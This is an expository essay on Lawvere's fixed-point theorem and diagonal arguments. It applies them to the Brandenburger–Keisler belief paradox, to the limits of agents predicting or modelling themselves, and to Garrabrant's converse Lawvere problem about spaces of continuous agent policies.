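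Even if players can assume only finite sets, the construction needs a second infinite series of stages after the first. At the limit stage, some types list finitely many possibilities at every level, but the number keeps growing with the level, so no finite set matches them. Removing these types leaves others that considered them possible, and the second series removes those step by step.

D is too large for P. If it had fewer than κ members, Bob would assume it in some state, and Ann would have a type that considered only that state possible, which gives the contradiction again. Negation also fails, because each player has at least κ states and so the complement of a small set is too large for P. Abramsky and Zvesper report that "and", "or", both quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes" all still work. The result for "believes" requires κ to be inaccessible, because the types that believe a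 given set correspond to its subsets.

However, these operations only produce small sets from small sets, and many ordinary statements hold in a set of states that is not small. Ann goes up in at least κ states, one for each of her types, so Bob can't assume "Ann goes up". He can believe it, but only if he also rules out most of the types she might have. For the same reason, he can never be completely ignorant about Ann. A model that excludes D by size therefore also excludes some of the simplest beliefs in game theory.

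### Closed sets

The second example uses Stone spaces, which are compact spaces where, for any two distinct points, some set that is both closed and open contains one but not the other. A player can assume any closed set. The construction now ends at the first limit stage, because two different closed sets always differ at some finite stage. The same logical operations survive as before. D is open but not closed, for the same reason as in Brandenburger and Keisler's model.

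That model is closely related to this one. In that model, several types may assume the same set, whereas here each closed set has exactly one type. However, that model allows a continuous range of strategies, such as the prices in an interval, which do not form a Stone space.

This model restricts what the players can assume much less than the model with small sets does. If each player has finitely many strategies, any predicate that depends only on a player's choice and on their type at some finite stage is both closed and open. The other player can therefore assume either the predicate or its negation, as long as the one assumed isn't empty. Examples are "Ann goes up" and "Ann doesn't believe that Bob expects her to go up".

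Ann is rational if no other strategy would certainly do better given what she considers possible. Whether she is rational depends only on her choice and her stage-1 type. Whether she believes Bob is rational depends on her stage-2 type, and so on. The statement that Ann is rational, believes Bob is rational, believes that he believes she is rational, and so on without end, corresponds to an intersection of closed sets, so Bob can assume that too.

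D is different because it depends on whether Bob considers Ann's exact state possible, rather than one that agrees with it for a million levels. If Ann's state is in D, we can tell at some finite stage, but if it isn't, there may be no stage at which we can tell.

This seems a small loss in exchange for completeness, though it may matter for some purposes. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether any logic has complete models for every game, can express notions such as rationality, and yields the various solution concepts that game theorists use.

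### Ordered states

The third example comes from domain theory, which computer scientists use to describe partial information. States form an algebraic lattice, a complete lattice in which every element is the least upper bound of the finite pieces of information below it. The sets of natural numbers in Higuchi's complete table form one such lattice. Strategies are also ordered, with "no choice specified" at the bottom and "up" above it.

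Abramsky and Zvesper let P be either of two powerdomains. In the lower powerdomain, a player can assume Scott-closed sets, which contain everything below any of their members and the least upper bound of any increasing chain in them. In the upper powerdomain, a player can assume compact sets that contain everything above any of their members. Both constructions end at the first limit stage.

D breaks the rule about order. In the lower case, the Tarski–Knaster theorem gives a type t for Ann and a type u for Bob that refer to each other. If Ann has type t, she considers possible one state in which Bob has type u, and every state below it. If Bob has type u, he considers possible the state in which Ann has type t and no specified choice, and every state below it.

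When Ann has type t and no specified choice, she considers possible a state in which Bob considers her actual state possible, so her state is not in D. When she has type t and goes up, she considers the same states of Bob's possible, but in all of them he rules out her going up, so her state is in D. D therefore contains the second state but not the first, which lies below it, so D isn't Scott-closed. The upper case is the mirror image.

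Abramsky and Zvesper say that the usual operations except negation still work here, provided that one sometimes enlarges a set by adding everything below or above its members. This proviso is a serious limitation, because the predicate "Bob assumes p" isn't in either class for most p, and enlarging it gives exactly "Bob believes p". In both versions, if Ann considers anything possible, she must consider it possible that Bob considers nothing possible. She can therefore never be sure that he assumes a given nonempty predicate. The model avoids the paradox partly because Ann cannot have most beliefs of the form "Bob assumes p", including harmless ones.

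### Changing the logic

"Bob's assumption" is a description, so Ann can believe that Bob's assumption is wrong without knowing what it is. Holliday and Pacuit compare the phrase to "the strangest proposition that Bob believes". They developed a logic of belief that handles such descriptions, and used it to connect the paradox with the Knower paradox, a paradox about knowledge that is related to the liar paradox. They use their logic to analyse the paradoxical sentence but do not try to make the sentence true.

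Başkent's dissertation, *Some Non-Classical Methods in Epistemic Logic and Games* (2012), tried to make it true in two ways. One replaces ordinary sets with hypersets, which can be members of themselves, and the other changes the logic. A later article, *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (2015), presents models from both approaches as solving the paradox, but the arguments in the dissertation support a more limited conclusion.

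With hypersets, a state can be the set of states it considers possible. Başkent gives two models as counterexamples to the lemmas behind the impossibility theorem. In the first, Ann and Bob have one state each and consider each other's state possible, a case Brandenburger and Keisler exclude. The second contains a state of Ann's that is a member of itself. This state falls outside D only because D, as defined there, also depends on what Ann considers possible about herself. If D concerns only her beliefs about Bob, the state is in D, and Bob no longer assumes D.

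Hypersets could hardly have helped, because the two-step argument depends only on the relations between states, not on what the states are made of. Başkent also concludes that some sentence of this kind remains impossible with hypersets.

The other approach uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, so a statement and its negation can both be true in the same state. In Başkent's models, predicates are closed sets, and the negation of a predicate is its complement together with the complement's boundary. A predicate and its negation therefore overlap at their common boundary, and Başkent argues that Ann can believe that Bob assumes D if her state lies on that boundary.

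A small example shows how this can work. Let Ann's states be the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob's u and v.

| State | What the player considers possible |
|---|---|
| Ann's ½ | u |
| Ann's other states | v |
| Bob's u | the numbers from 0 to ½ |
| Bob's v | the numbers from ½ to 1 |

With the new negation, "Bob in u does not consider x possible" holds from ½ to 1, and "Bob in v does not consider x possible" holds from 0 to ½. D is therefore the set of numbers from 0 to ½, and it includes ½ even though Bob in u also considers that state possible. Bob assumes this same set in u. In state ½, Ann considers only u possible, so she believes that Bob assumes D.

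Lawvere's theorem does not rule this out, because the new negation does not commute with substitution. Whether the negation of a predicate holds at ½ depends on nearby numbers as well as on ½. However, a game theorist can no longer infer from Ann's state being in D that Bob has ruled that state out in every state she considers possible.

Başkent also claims that the sentence remains impossible in some paraconsistent models. The proof applies Lawvere's theorem to a category with at most one arrow between any two objects. The only arrow from an object to itself is then the identity, so the theorem implies nothing about negation. The claim is still true, because if every set of states is closed, no predicate has a boundary and the new negation is the same as the ordinary one.

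The impossibility theorem still holds in the example with the numbers from 0 to 1. With ordinary negation, ½ is not in D, because Bob in u considers it possible. D is then the set of numbers from 0 up to but not including ½, so it does not include its edge, like D in the model with closed sets. Bob does not assume this set in either of his states. The new negation adds the edge, and Bob can assume the resulting predicate, but it is not the predicate in the original paradox.

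## What the theorem says about an agent modelling itself

Game theorists encountered the paradox while looking for models that contain every belief, and AI safety researchers encountered diagonal arguments while asking whether an agent can accurately model a world that contains it. The answer that an agent cannot fully model itself could mean at least four things.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No set of agents contains every policy with two possible actions | proved |
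| No agent can predict every agent, contrarians included | proved, if contrarians learn the predictions about them in time |
| No agent can hold its own full description | false |
| An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a full copy of it | true of most finite worlds |

Diagonal arguments prove the claims about policies and predictions. The claim about descriptions is false, because a program can print its own text. The claim about copies depends on a counting argument.

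### A table of actions

Let A be a set of agents that can read each other's source code, and let V be {0, 1}, where 1 means help and 0 means refuse. Let f(x, y) be what agent x does when it observes agent y. Agent x's policy is then the function from A to V that sends each y to f(x, y). If every such function were some agent's policy, f would be weakly point-surjective, and by Lawvere's theorem the map that swaps 0 and 1 would have a fixed point. It has none, so some policy belongs to no agent. One such policy is p(y) = 1 − f(y, y), which does the opposite of what y does when y observes itself. No agent can have this policy, because when it observed itself it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

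Suppose there are three agents. Helper always helps, Refuser always refuses, and Copier does whatever the agent it observes does on observing itself.

| | Helper | Refuser | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helper** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copier** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The contrarian policy here is 0, 1, 0. It refuses Helper and Copier and helps Refuser, which none of the three agents does. Copier's policy also depends on the diagonal, but it causes no contradiction. When Copier observes itself, it has to do whatever it does, and both helping and refusing satisfy this, so the last cell could just as consistently be 0 as 1. A policy can therefore refer to the agent's own behaviour, and the contrarian is ruled out only because it reverses that behaviour.

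This result limits how varied a set of agents can be, whatever those agents know. All three could store the whole table, including their own rows, and the contrarian policy would still be missing.

If the agents are programs, we can write one that tries to follow the contrarian policy. Given the code of an agent y, it runs y on that code and reverses the result. Given its own code, it never acts, because it would first have to finish running itself. Universal machines avoid the diagonal argument in the same way, as *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) notes at the start.

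The claim about policies therefore assumes that every agent always acts. For such agents, Higuchi proves a computable version. If a program computes every entry of a table and every entry is 0 or 1, then some computable policy is missing from the rows. (Agents that choose probabilities are a different case, because 1 − v then has the fixed point ½.)

### A table of predictions

Now let f(x, y) be agent x's prediction of what agent y will do. A contrarian learns what some predictor expects of it and does the opposite. If c is a contrarian for x, then c does 1 − f(x, c), so x is wrong about c.

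Another predictor may still be right about c, for instance by working out x's prediction and reversing it. To show that no predictor in a set is right about everyone, we need a contrarian for each predictor. Yanofsky's version of the argument covers this case because it allows rows and columns to have different labels. The rows are the predictors, the columns are the contrarians, and β sends each contrarian to the predictor it defies. Contrarian t then does 1 − f(β(t), t), so no row matches what the contrarians do. In the diagonal version, each agent is its own contrarian. It predicts its own action and then does the opposite, so every agent is wrong about itself.

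Suppose a predictor reads any program's code and always answers 0 or 1 to predict what the program will do. We can easily write a contrarian program c that runs the predictor on c's own code and does the opposite. Since the predictor always answers, c always acts, and the prediction is wrong. Improving the predictor doesn't help, because we can write a new contrarian for the improved one.

But the contrarian has to learn the prediction before it acts. A prediction that stays hidden until then can be right about any agent. A time limit can keep the prediction from an agent too. Suppose every agent must act within a million steps and the predictor needs two million. No agent can finish running the predictor, so it could be right about all of them. An agent with three million steps could run the predictor and then defy it.

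The response to the prediction must also have no fixed point. Yanofsky mentions an ancient puzzle in which a crocodile steals a child and promises to return it if and only if the mother correctly guesses whether he will. If she guessed that he would return the child, he could keep his promise whatever he did, because returning the child would make her right and keeping it would make her wrong. She instead guesses that he will keep the child, so he breaks his promise whatever he does, because returning the child makes her wrong and keeping it makes her right.

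The same condition applies to self-prediction. An agent that predicts its own action and then does what it predicted is always right about itself.

### Can a predictor predict itself?

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used a contrarian, without mentioning Lawvere, in their 2015 MIRI slides *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. It considers every program that might be producing the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, so the method needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a program halts. A halting oracle only answers questions about machines that do not have one, so Solomonoff induction is not among the programs it considers.

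Fallenstein and colleagues rule out a different oracle, which programs could query about any program, including those that use the same oracle. It would report the program's output if there is one, and could answer either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever. Their counterexample is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite of the answer. This program always halts, so the oracle would have to report its output correctly, but either answer would be wrong.

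This proof is valid without Lawvere's theorem. It shows that no oracle gives definite and correct answers about every machine that can consult it. It does not show that a machine cannot describe itself, since the program has to refer to itself in order to ask the question. (The slides go on to an oracle that sometimes answers at random.)

The same difficulty affects AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions. Whether AIXI would fail if it were embedded in its world is a separate question. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reported finding no solid formal proof that it would. Wyeth and Hutter then investigated the question and obtained both positive and negative results.

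Demski and Garrabrant claim more broadly that the paradoxes of self-reference make it "not just wildly impractical, but in a certain sense impossible" for an agent's model to reflect the world accurately. They argue from the liar paradox and from a mapmaker whose map the road builders read and then disobey. They also say that drawing a map of a territory that contains the map is fine if the world "holds still". The map would also be accurate if the builders followed it. Their example therefore supports the claim about contrarians, but it doesn't show that an agent's model of itself must be wrong when nothing in the world works against the model.

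A later forum post, *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), leaves this condition out. It calls one agent strictly more competent than another if the first can easily predict everything the second will do, including how the second will react to attempts to predict it. habryka uses "diagonalize against someone" to mean predicting them and choosing the action that best exploits the prediction. The post argues that two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both do this. If one predicts rock and plays paper, the other foresees the paper and plays scissors, so the first player's prediction was wrong.

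Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and each foresees the other's move and tries to beat it. Let α send each move to the move that beats it, so that rock goes to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. If Bob plays b, Ann foresees it and plays α(b). Bob foresees that and plays α(α(b)). Both predictions are right only if b = α(α(b)), which would make b a fixed point of α applied twice. There is no such b, because two steps around a cycle of three never lead back to the start. If Ann and Bob instead wanted to match each other's move, each would copy the move they foresaw. Every move would then be a fixed point, and both could predict correctly.

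An earlier wording of the post claimed that if one agent can predict another, the second cannot predict the first. A commenter objected that this holds only if one of them acts against the prediction, and habryka agreed and revised the argument. The comments on *Diagonalization* also name Lawvere's theorem. One describes the method as constructing a function without fixed points, and adds that this works for the functions agents use to turn beliefs into actions. This requires the beliefs to be about the same things as the actions.

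The same discussion covers a case where the predictor is the weaker party. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is so simple that the agent can work out everything it does. The agent could easily outwit it, but does better to stay predictable if it wants the large sum. So a simple predictor can be right about a sophisticated agent, even one that can model the predictor in full.

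### Holding a description and knowing what it implies

The contrarian program c runs the predictor on its own code, so the proof that no program predicts every other program relies on programs being able to obtain their own full description. It may seem that they can't, because a text that contained a copy of itself would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. The following instruction avoids this regress:

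> Print the following text, then print it again inside quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again inside quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints an exact copy of it. It contains the same words twice, once as a command and once as text to print, and neither half has to contain the whole. Higuchi describes a one-line Python program that works the same way.

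The mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which Yanofsky discusses, also output their own descriptions. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and it also covers programs that do more with their code than print it. The recursion theorem uses Lawvere's theorem in the forward direction, so citing Lawvere to show that an agent cannot hold its own description would reverse what the theorem implies.

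In 2018, agent foundations researchers published exercises in which readers prove Cantor's theorem, extend it to any set of values with a function to itself that has no fixed points, and then reverse the argument to find a fixed point. A computable version leads to the halting problem. Later exercises ask for a quine and for a program that applies any given function to its own source code, for example to print it backwards. The exercises don't name Lawvere, but an overview published with them uses his theorem as the main example of a diagonal fixed point. According to the overview, quines give a basic reason to think that an agent's reasoning about itself could make sense at all.

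Two programs can also describe each other without one being a bigger program that contains the other. A commenter on *Diagonalization* gives the example of a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program.

One can have a description without knowing everything it implies. Higuchi shows that no general method can tell from a program's code whether it outputs 0 on every input. If there were such a method, we could use it to find out whether any program e halts on input x. We would write a new program that ignores its input, runs e on x, and outputs 0 if e halts. The new program outputs 0 on every input exactly when e halts on x, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a program's text contains a certain character.

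Yanofsky uses the recursion theorem to derive the general result, Rice's theorem. Suppose a test could tell from any program's code whether its behaviour has a certain property, which some programs have and others lack. A program could run this test on its own code. If the test reported that the program had the property, the program would behave like one that lacks it, and otherwise like one that has it. The test would be wrong about this program, so no such test can exist. The program contradicts the test in the same way that a contrarian contradicts a prediction.

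Such results rule out a method that works for every program, but they don't settle how much a particular agent can know about itself. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) presents a limit of the same kind. According to the paper, a consistent reasoning system whose theorems a program can list cannot compute, for arbitrary deterministic environments, how long its own agent's predictions will stay accurate.

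In a particular environment, an agent may easily work out how long its predictions will last, even if its errors grow quickly. Suppose a point moves around a circle with a circumference of 1, and its distance from the starting mark doubles at each step. An agent that measures the point's position with an error of 0.001 will be off by 0.064 after six steps and by 0.128 after seven. If it needs an error below 0.1, it can calculate that its predictions will last six steps.

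An agent can also go wrong because it knows its own code. In one version of the choice between five and ten dollars, Demski and Garrabrant write out the code of the agent and its universe, which refer to each other by quining. The agent looks for proofs of statements that specify how much it gets if it takes the five and how much if it takes the ten. If it finds a proof that the five gives more, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

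Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the five.
2. P is then true. The agent takes the five and gets five dollars. It doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
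4. By Löb's theorem, whenever a theory of this kind proves that a proof of P would make P true, it also proves P. So there is a proof of P, and the agent takes the five.

Every step here is correct, and so is the agent's description of itself. The problem is how the agent uses that description to compare actions it will not take.

### Fitting a world into a smaller agent

Suppose an agent has 100 bits of memory and its world, including the agent, has 1,000 bits. The world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states and the memory has 2¹⁰⁰, so some memory state has to stand for at least 2⁹⁰⁰ world states. The agent therefore cannot always record exactly which state the world is in. This argument does not use diagonalization, and it holds even if nothing in the world reacts to the agent.

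However, some worlds have short descriptions, such as a world of 1,000 zeros. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. This fits poorly with their introduction of Emmy, where they infer from her size that she cannot store even one valid hypothesis about the world. They reconcile the two by pointing out that in Bayesian theory, where beliefs are probabilities that an agent updates on evidence, knowing something usually includes knowing all its consequences. Emmy may have room for the laws and initial conditions but not for all their consequences.

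The same point came up in a forum discussion after adamShimi (2020) argued, in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, that agents are smaller than the world they live in and so have no room for an exact model of it. The commenter Vladimir Nesov called this inference an error and offered quines as a counterexample. Programs that behave identically can differ enormously in length, so an agent or a world has no single size.

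Nesov's example is an agent that correctly regards itself as program A. The world is a program that contains A′, which behaves exactly like A but has different code. A can include the world's entire code, even though A′ cannot. A's code is then longer than the code of the world the agent lives in. Working out that A′ is equivalent to A would help the agent see what its actions would lead to, but it doesn't need to know this at the start.

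adamShimi replied that the sentence had only summarised *Embedded Agency*, and quoted its passage about agents and their own heads. Nesov answered that the words "in every detail" do useful work in that passage, but that without its context the claim is invalid. This seems right. A full copy of every detail takes as much room as the details do, whereas an exact description may take much less.

Another commenter, johnswentworth, described how an agent might use such a description. If an agent's model of the world includes the agent, it must also include the model itself. A construction like a quine makes this possible if the agent expands only the parts of the model it needs. The question is then which queries the agent can answer from the model, and how quickly.

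The counting argument also requires a finite world. A reader of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain small exact copies of the whole, and another replied that this takes infinitely many points, while real computers have finite memory. The argument about contrarians doesn't require finiteness, because an agent with infinite memory would still be wrong about its contrarian. The counting argument, in turn, doesn't depend on contrarians, since a small agent in a finite world without them has no room for a full copy of that world.

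*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) mixes the two arguments. It argues that, by Lawvere's theorem, a machine with a time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit because there is no surjection from the machine's states to the functions on those states. But no such surjection exists for any set with more than one member, however much time the machine has.

The paper also assumes that simulating a computation always takes longer than running it, and this limits the simulation. If a machine's whole run takes 1,000 steps, simulating that run takes more than 1,000, so the run cannot include the simulation. This is the same counting argument with steps in place of bits. The machine may still be able to predict its own output by a shorter route. For example, a program that always outputs 0 can do so without simulating anything.

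## Whether a space of agents can contain every continuous policy

No set of agents that must choose between 0 and 1 contains every policy, but the proof does not apply to agents that choose a probability. In March 2017 Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, asked whether a space of such agents could contain every continuous policy. He and his colleagues came to call this the converse Lawvere problem. It is a converse because Lawvere's theorem shows that a complete table implies fixed points, while Garrabrant asked whether a complete table exists for [0, 1], where every continuous function already has a fixed point.

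### What Garrabrant asked for

Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, imagines an agent that observes one other agent and then takes action A or action B. Its policy gives the probability of A for each agent it might observe, so if X is the collection of all agents, a policy is a function from X to [0, 1]. The entry in row x and column y of the table h is the probability that x takes A on observing y.

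X is a topological space, a set with certain subsets designated as open. A function is continuous if, for every open set of outputs, the inputs it maps into that set form an open set. Garrabrant writes [0, 1]ˣ for the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1], and asks whether there is an X with a continuous surjection onto [0, 1]ˣ.

He wants a surjection so that every continuous policy belongs to some agent, and he wants it to be continuous so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Continuity also allows other agents to base their policies on how that agent behaves. For example, an agent might have the policy "take A as often as the observed agent does on meeting Carol". If a tiny change in an agent could completely change how it treats Carol, this policy would be discontinuous, and no agent in X could have it.

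The problem is easy without the second requirement. A continuous function from [0, 1] to itself is determined by its values at rational numbers, so there are as many such functions as numbers in [0, 1]. We can therefore let the agents be those numbers and assign each policy to one of them. But agents 0.5 and 0.500001 may then have unrelated policies, and the diagonal h(y, y) may be discontinuous, in which case Lawvere's proof can't use it.

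Garrabrant asks for the space "in some convenient category of topological spaces". This condition matters because the set of continuous functions does not always have an exponential topology, a topology that makes continuous maps into [0, 1]ˣ correspond exactly to continuous tables. For example, no such topology exists when X is the space of rational numbers. In a convenient category, spaces and products are defined so that function spaces always exist. Garrabrant also gives a version without function spaces, asking instead for a continuous h from X × X to [0, 1] whose rows include every continuous function.

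One commenter doubted that agents should be continuous. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. That player should always show heads if the opponent shows heads with probability 0.51, and always show tails if the probability is 0.49. The best policy jumps at ½, and a continuous policy can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, so no agent in X plays the game perfectly.

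### What remains of the diagonal argument

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is that every continuous function from a finite-dimensional ball to itself has a fixed point. The interval [0, 1] is the one-dimensional ball, so no continuous α can replace the flip, which has no fixed point. The contrarian policy p(y) = 1 − h(y, y) therefore leads to no contradiction. An agent with this policy takes A with probability ½ when it observes itself, which is consistent because 1 − ½ = ½. Garrabrant warns that most people first expect a diagonal argument against X, and that the standard one does not apply.

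The method still rules out some spaces, because p only has to be continuous and differ from h(y, y) for every y. It doesn't have to be built from a single α. Suppose that the agents are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and that two agents are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. This space is compact, which means that whenever open sets cover it, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. So for some n, the first n bits of y determine h(y, y) to within 0.1. Let p(y) be 1 if this estimate is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Then p is continuous, since it depends on only n bits, and it differs from h(y, y) by at least 0.4 everywhere, so no agent has this policy.

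If the agents formed an interval, p would have to pass through every value between 0 and 1 to switch from one to the other, and it might meet the diagonal on the way.

### Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's

Garrabrant had a second motive, which he thought might appeal more to people with little interest in agents. He sorts the fixed-point theorems that decision theorists use into two clusters. The first includes Lawvere's theorem, the diagonal lemma and quines, and leads to Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem. The second includes Brouwer's theorem, the intermediate value theorem and Kakutani's theorem, a version of Brouwer's for set-valued functions. Game theorists use the second cluster to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

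If X existed, Lawvere's four-line proof would show that every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* points out that proving the theorem this way for the n-dimensional ball Bⁿ would require a space X with a continuous surjection onto the functions from X to Bⁿ. Garrabrant credits Qiaochu Yuan with noticing the connection to Lawvere and with asking the same question three years earlier.

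### The circle and the homeomorphism

If we replace [0, 1] with a circle, Lawvere's theorem rules out every X, because a quarter turn has no fixed point. Garrabrant suggests checking whether any proposed construction would work just as well for a circle, because if it would, it contains a mistake.

He had first asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0, 1]ˣ, a continuous one-to-one matching whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, proved that this is impossible. The inverse would take each policy to the agent that has it. In Lawvere's proof for a function α from [0, 1] to itself, a small change in α would then make a small change in p, in the agent x that represents p, and so in the fixed point h(x, x). This would give a rule that picks a fixed point of every α and varies continuously with α.

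No such rule exists. The function that adds a small ε to v and stops at 1 has only the fixed point 1, and the function that subtracts ε and stops at 0 has only the fixed point 0. As ε shrinks, both functions approach the identity, so the rule would have to pick a number close to both 1 and 0 for the identity. *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2012) studies this requirement for spaces in general and finds that it restricts them severely.

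Eisenstat's argument doesn't exclude a surjection, because a surjection need not have a continuous inverse. It does mean that if a solution exists, there is no continuous way to choose an agent for each policy.

### Policies that need too much precision

The mathematician David Simmons posted three negative results in the comments on Garrabrant's post. Alex Mennen found gaps in the early versions of the proofs and later collected the corrected results in one comment.

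The first result concerns uniformly continuous functions on a metric space, a space with a distance between any two points. A function is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance on the output, a single tolerance on the input works everywhere. Simmons proved that no uniformly continuous table has every uniformly continuous function among its rows.

For example, let the agents be the numbers from 0 to 1, and suppose that moving the observed agent by a distance d changes any entry by at most 1,000d. Then no row is the square root function, because the square root rises by 0.0001 between 0 and 0.00000001, while a row can change by at most 0.00001 over that interval. A different table might include the square root, but its entries would have some other limit on how fast they change, and some other continuous function would exceed that limit.

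For the general case, Simmons takes pairs of agents xₖ and yₖ so close together that every row changes by less than 2⁻ᵏ between them. He thins out the pairs so that they do not interfere with one another, then builds a uniformly continuous function that is 0 at every yₖ but more than 2⁻ᵏ at xₖ. If the points of the space are all at least some fixed distance apart, there are no such pairs, but every function on the space is uniformly continuous, so Cantor's argument applies.

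Mennen suggested that this version matters because a policy must be uniformly continuous if the agent is to compute its action to any given precision with resources that do not depend on what it observes. Simmons read his own proof similarly, as showing that some policies require more resources for telling observations apart than an agent has.

Simmons then asked what happens if we include only the policies that the agents' resources allow. Let the agents again be infinite sequences of bits, and consider the policies that give 0 or 1 depending on the first n bits of the observed agent. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ of these, so an agent needs at least 2ⁿ bits to specify which one it has. For n = 10 this is 1,024 bits, and for n = 30 it is more than a billion. A table containing all these policies exists, but it has to read exponentially more of the acting agent than of the observed agent. He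 concluded that nobody could feasibly implement it. The contrarian policy does not rule out this table, because it would have to read 2ⁿ bits of the observed agent and so is not one of the policies considered.

Simmons's second result allows functions that are uniformly continuous on every bounded set, but not necessarily on the whole space. The proof is similar, except that the k-th pair of agents is chosen by considering only the rows within distance k of some fixed agent. Every agent is within distance k of the fixed one once k is large enough, so its policy differs from the new function on all but finitely many pairs.

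The third result covers ordinary continuous functions when X is a locally compact Polish space, such as the line or the plane. A Polish space has a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and a metric under which the space has no gaps. In a locally compact space, every point has a compact region around it. Simmons shows that every locally compact Polish space has a metric in which closed, bounded sets are compact. For the open interval from 0 to 1, such a metric stretches the interval to the length of the whole line. Continuous functions are uniformly continuous on compact sets, so the second result applies.

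### Spaces made of countably many compact pieces

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, at first hoped that the line with the natural numbers removed would be a solution. He later proved that neither this space nor any other countable union of manifolds works. (A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary Euclidean space close up.)

Compactness is the main obstacle. A continuous function takes compact spaces to compact spaces, and the space of policies is too big to be compact unless there are only finitely many agents. Armstrong extended this argument to spaces made of countably many compact pieces, such as the line, which is a union of closed intervals of finite length. He also assumed that every point at the edge of a set is the limit of some sequence in the set.

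1. Take a sequence of different agents y₁, y₂, … that converges to an agent y. A continuous policy gives each of them a probability, and these probabilities converge to the one for y.
2. Every convergent sequence of probabilities comes from some continuous policy on X. So if X had an agent for every policy, we could map X continuously onto the space of convergent sequences.
3. That space would then be a union of countably many compact pieces, the images of the pieces of X.
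4. None of these pieces contains a whole ball, however small. Starting from any sequence, we can change only the n-th probability by a small ε. Doing this for each n gives infinitely many sequences, all close to the original and all at distance ε from each other, which cannot happen inside a compact piece.
5. By Baire's theorem, a metric space without gaps is never a countable union of closed pieces like these. So X lacks an agent for some policy.

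Every locally compact Polish space satisfies Armstrong's conditions, so his argument covers Simmons's third result. It also rules out some spaces that are not locally compact, such as the union of all horizontal lines in the plane at rational heights. Any solution must be much larger or much stranger than these spaces.

### When the answers are ordered

Even without a flip, a complete table may not exist, as a simpler case shows. Suppose the answers are again 0 and 1, but 0 is below 1 and only functions that preserve order are allowed. Swapping the answers reverses their order, so it is excluded, and the three remaining functions from {0, 1} to itself all have fixed points. Lawvere's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a complete table. But Trimble, in *Cantor's theorem for posets*, proves that none exists, whatever ordered set the agents form.

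If we restrict the functions further, to the Scott-continuous ones, a complete table does exist. The agents are the sets of natural numbers from Higuchi's example, in which every allowed function from sets to sets has a row. Given a policy with answers 0 and 1, we replace the answer 0 with the empty set and the answer 1 with {0}. The resulting function has a row in Higuchi's table, and reading each entry of that row as 1 if it contains 0, and as 0 otherwise, recovers the policy.

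A commenter named Marcello observed that the same trick would solve Garrabrant's problem for any X that has a complete table of functions from X to itself, if one could continuously translate [0, 1] into X and back. This is impossible with Higuchi's sets because, in their topology, any open set that contains the empty set contains every other set, so every continuous function from them to the ordinary interval is constant.

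### McCallum's preprint

In 2020 the mathematician Rupert McCallum thought he had found a solution. His agents were strings of 0s and 1s of length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. The problem, Mennen pointed out, was that the construction needed one topology for the agents as they act and a different one for the agents as others observe them. McCallum then argued for the opposite answer. *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) presents a proof that no topological space X has a continuous surjection onto [0, 1]ˣ if the exponential topology exists.

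His argument relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive, while Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof. Lawvere's proof locates the fixed point once we have the table and the row for p. In 1963 V. P. Orevkov found a computable function from a square to itself that moves every computable point. McCallum considers a restricted universe of numbers, closed under computation, that contains a description of the supposed table. In this universe, some continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has no fixed point. But Lawvere's proof, carried out inside the universe, would give that function a fixed point, a contradiction.

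This proof appears to fail in one dimension, because no such function exists on [0, 1]. If a continuous function α has a rational fixed point, the universe contains it. If not, we can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. At each midpoint m, α(m) differs from m, so computing α(m) precisely enough shows whether it lies above or below m, and so which half to keep. A universe closed under computation therefore contains a fixed point for each of its continuous functions on [0, 1]. We may not be able to tell which case holds, so this doesn't give a single method for every α. Orevkov's example needs a square, so McCallum's reasoning could at best apply to agents that choose a pair of probabilities.

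McCallum's theorem, even if its proof is correct, would leave part of Garrabrant's question unanswered because it covers only spaces for which the exponential topology exists. It does not apply to the version with a table h and no function space. A convenient category may also use a different topology on products and function spaces. As Higuchi remarks, one has to specify the spaces and the function-space topology before citing a result of this kind.

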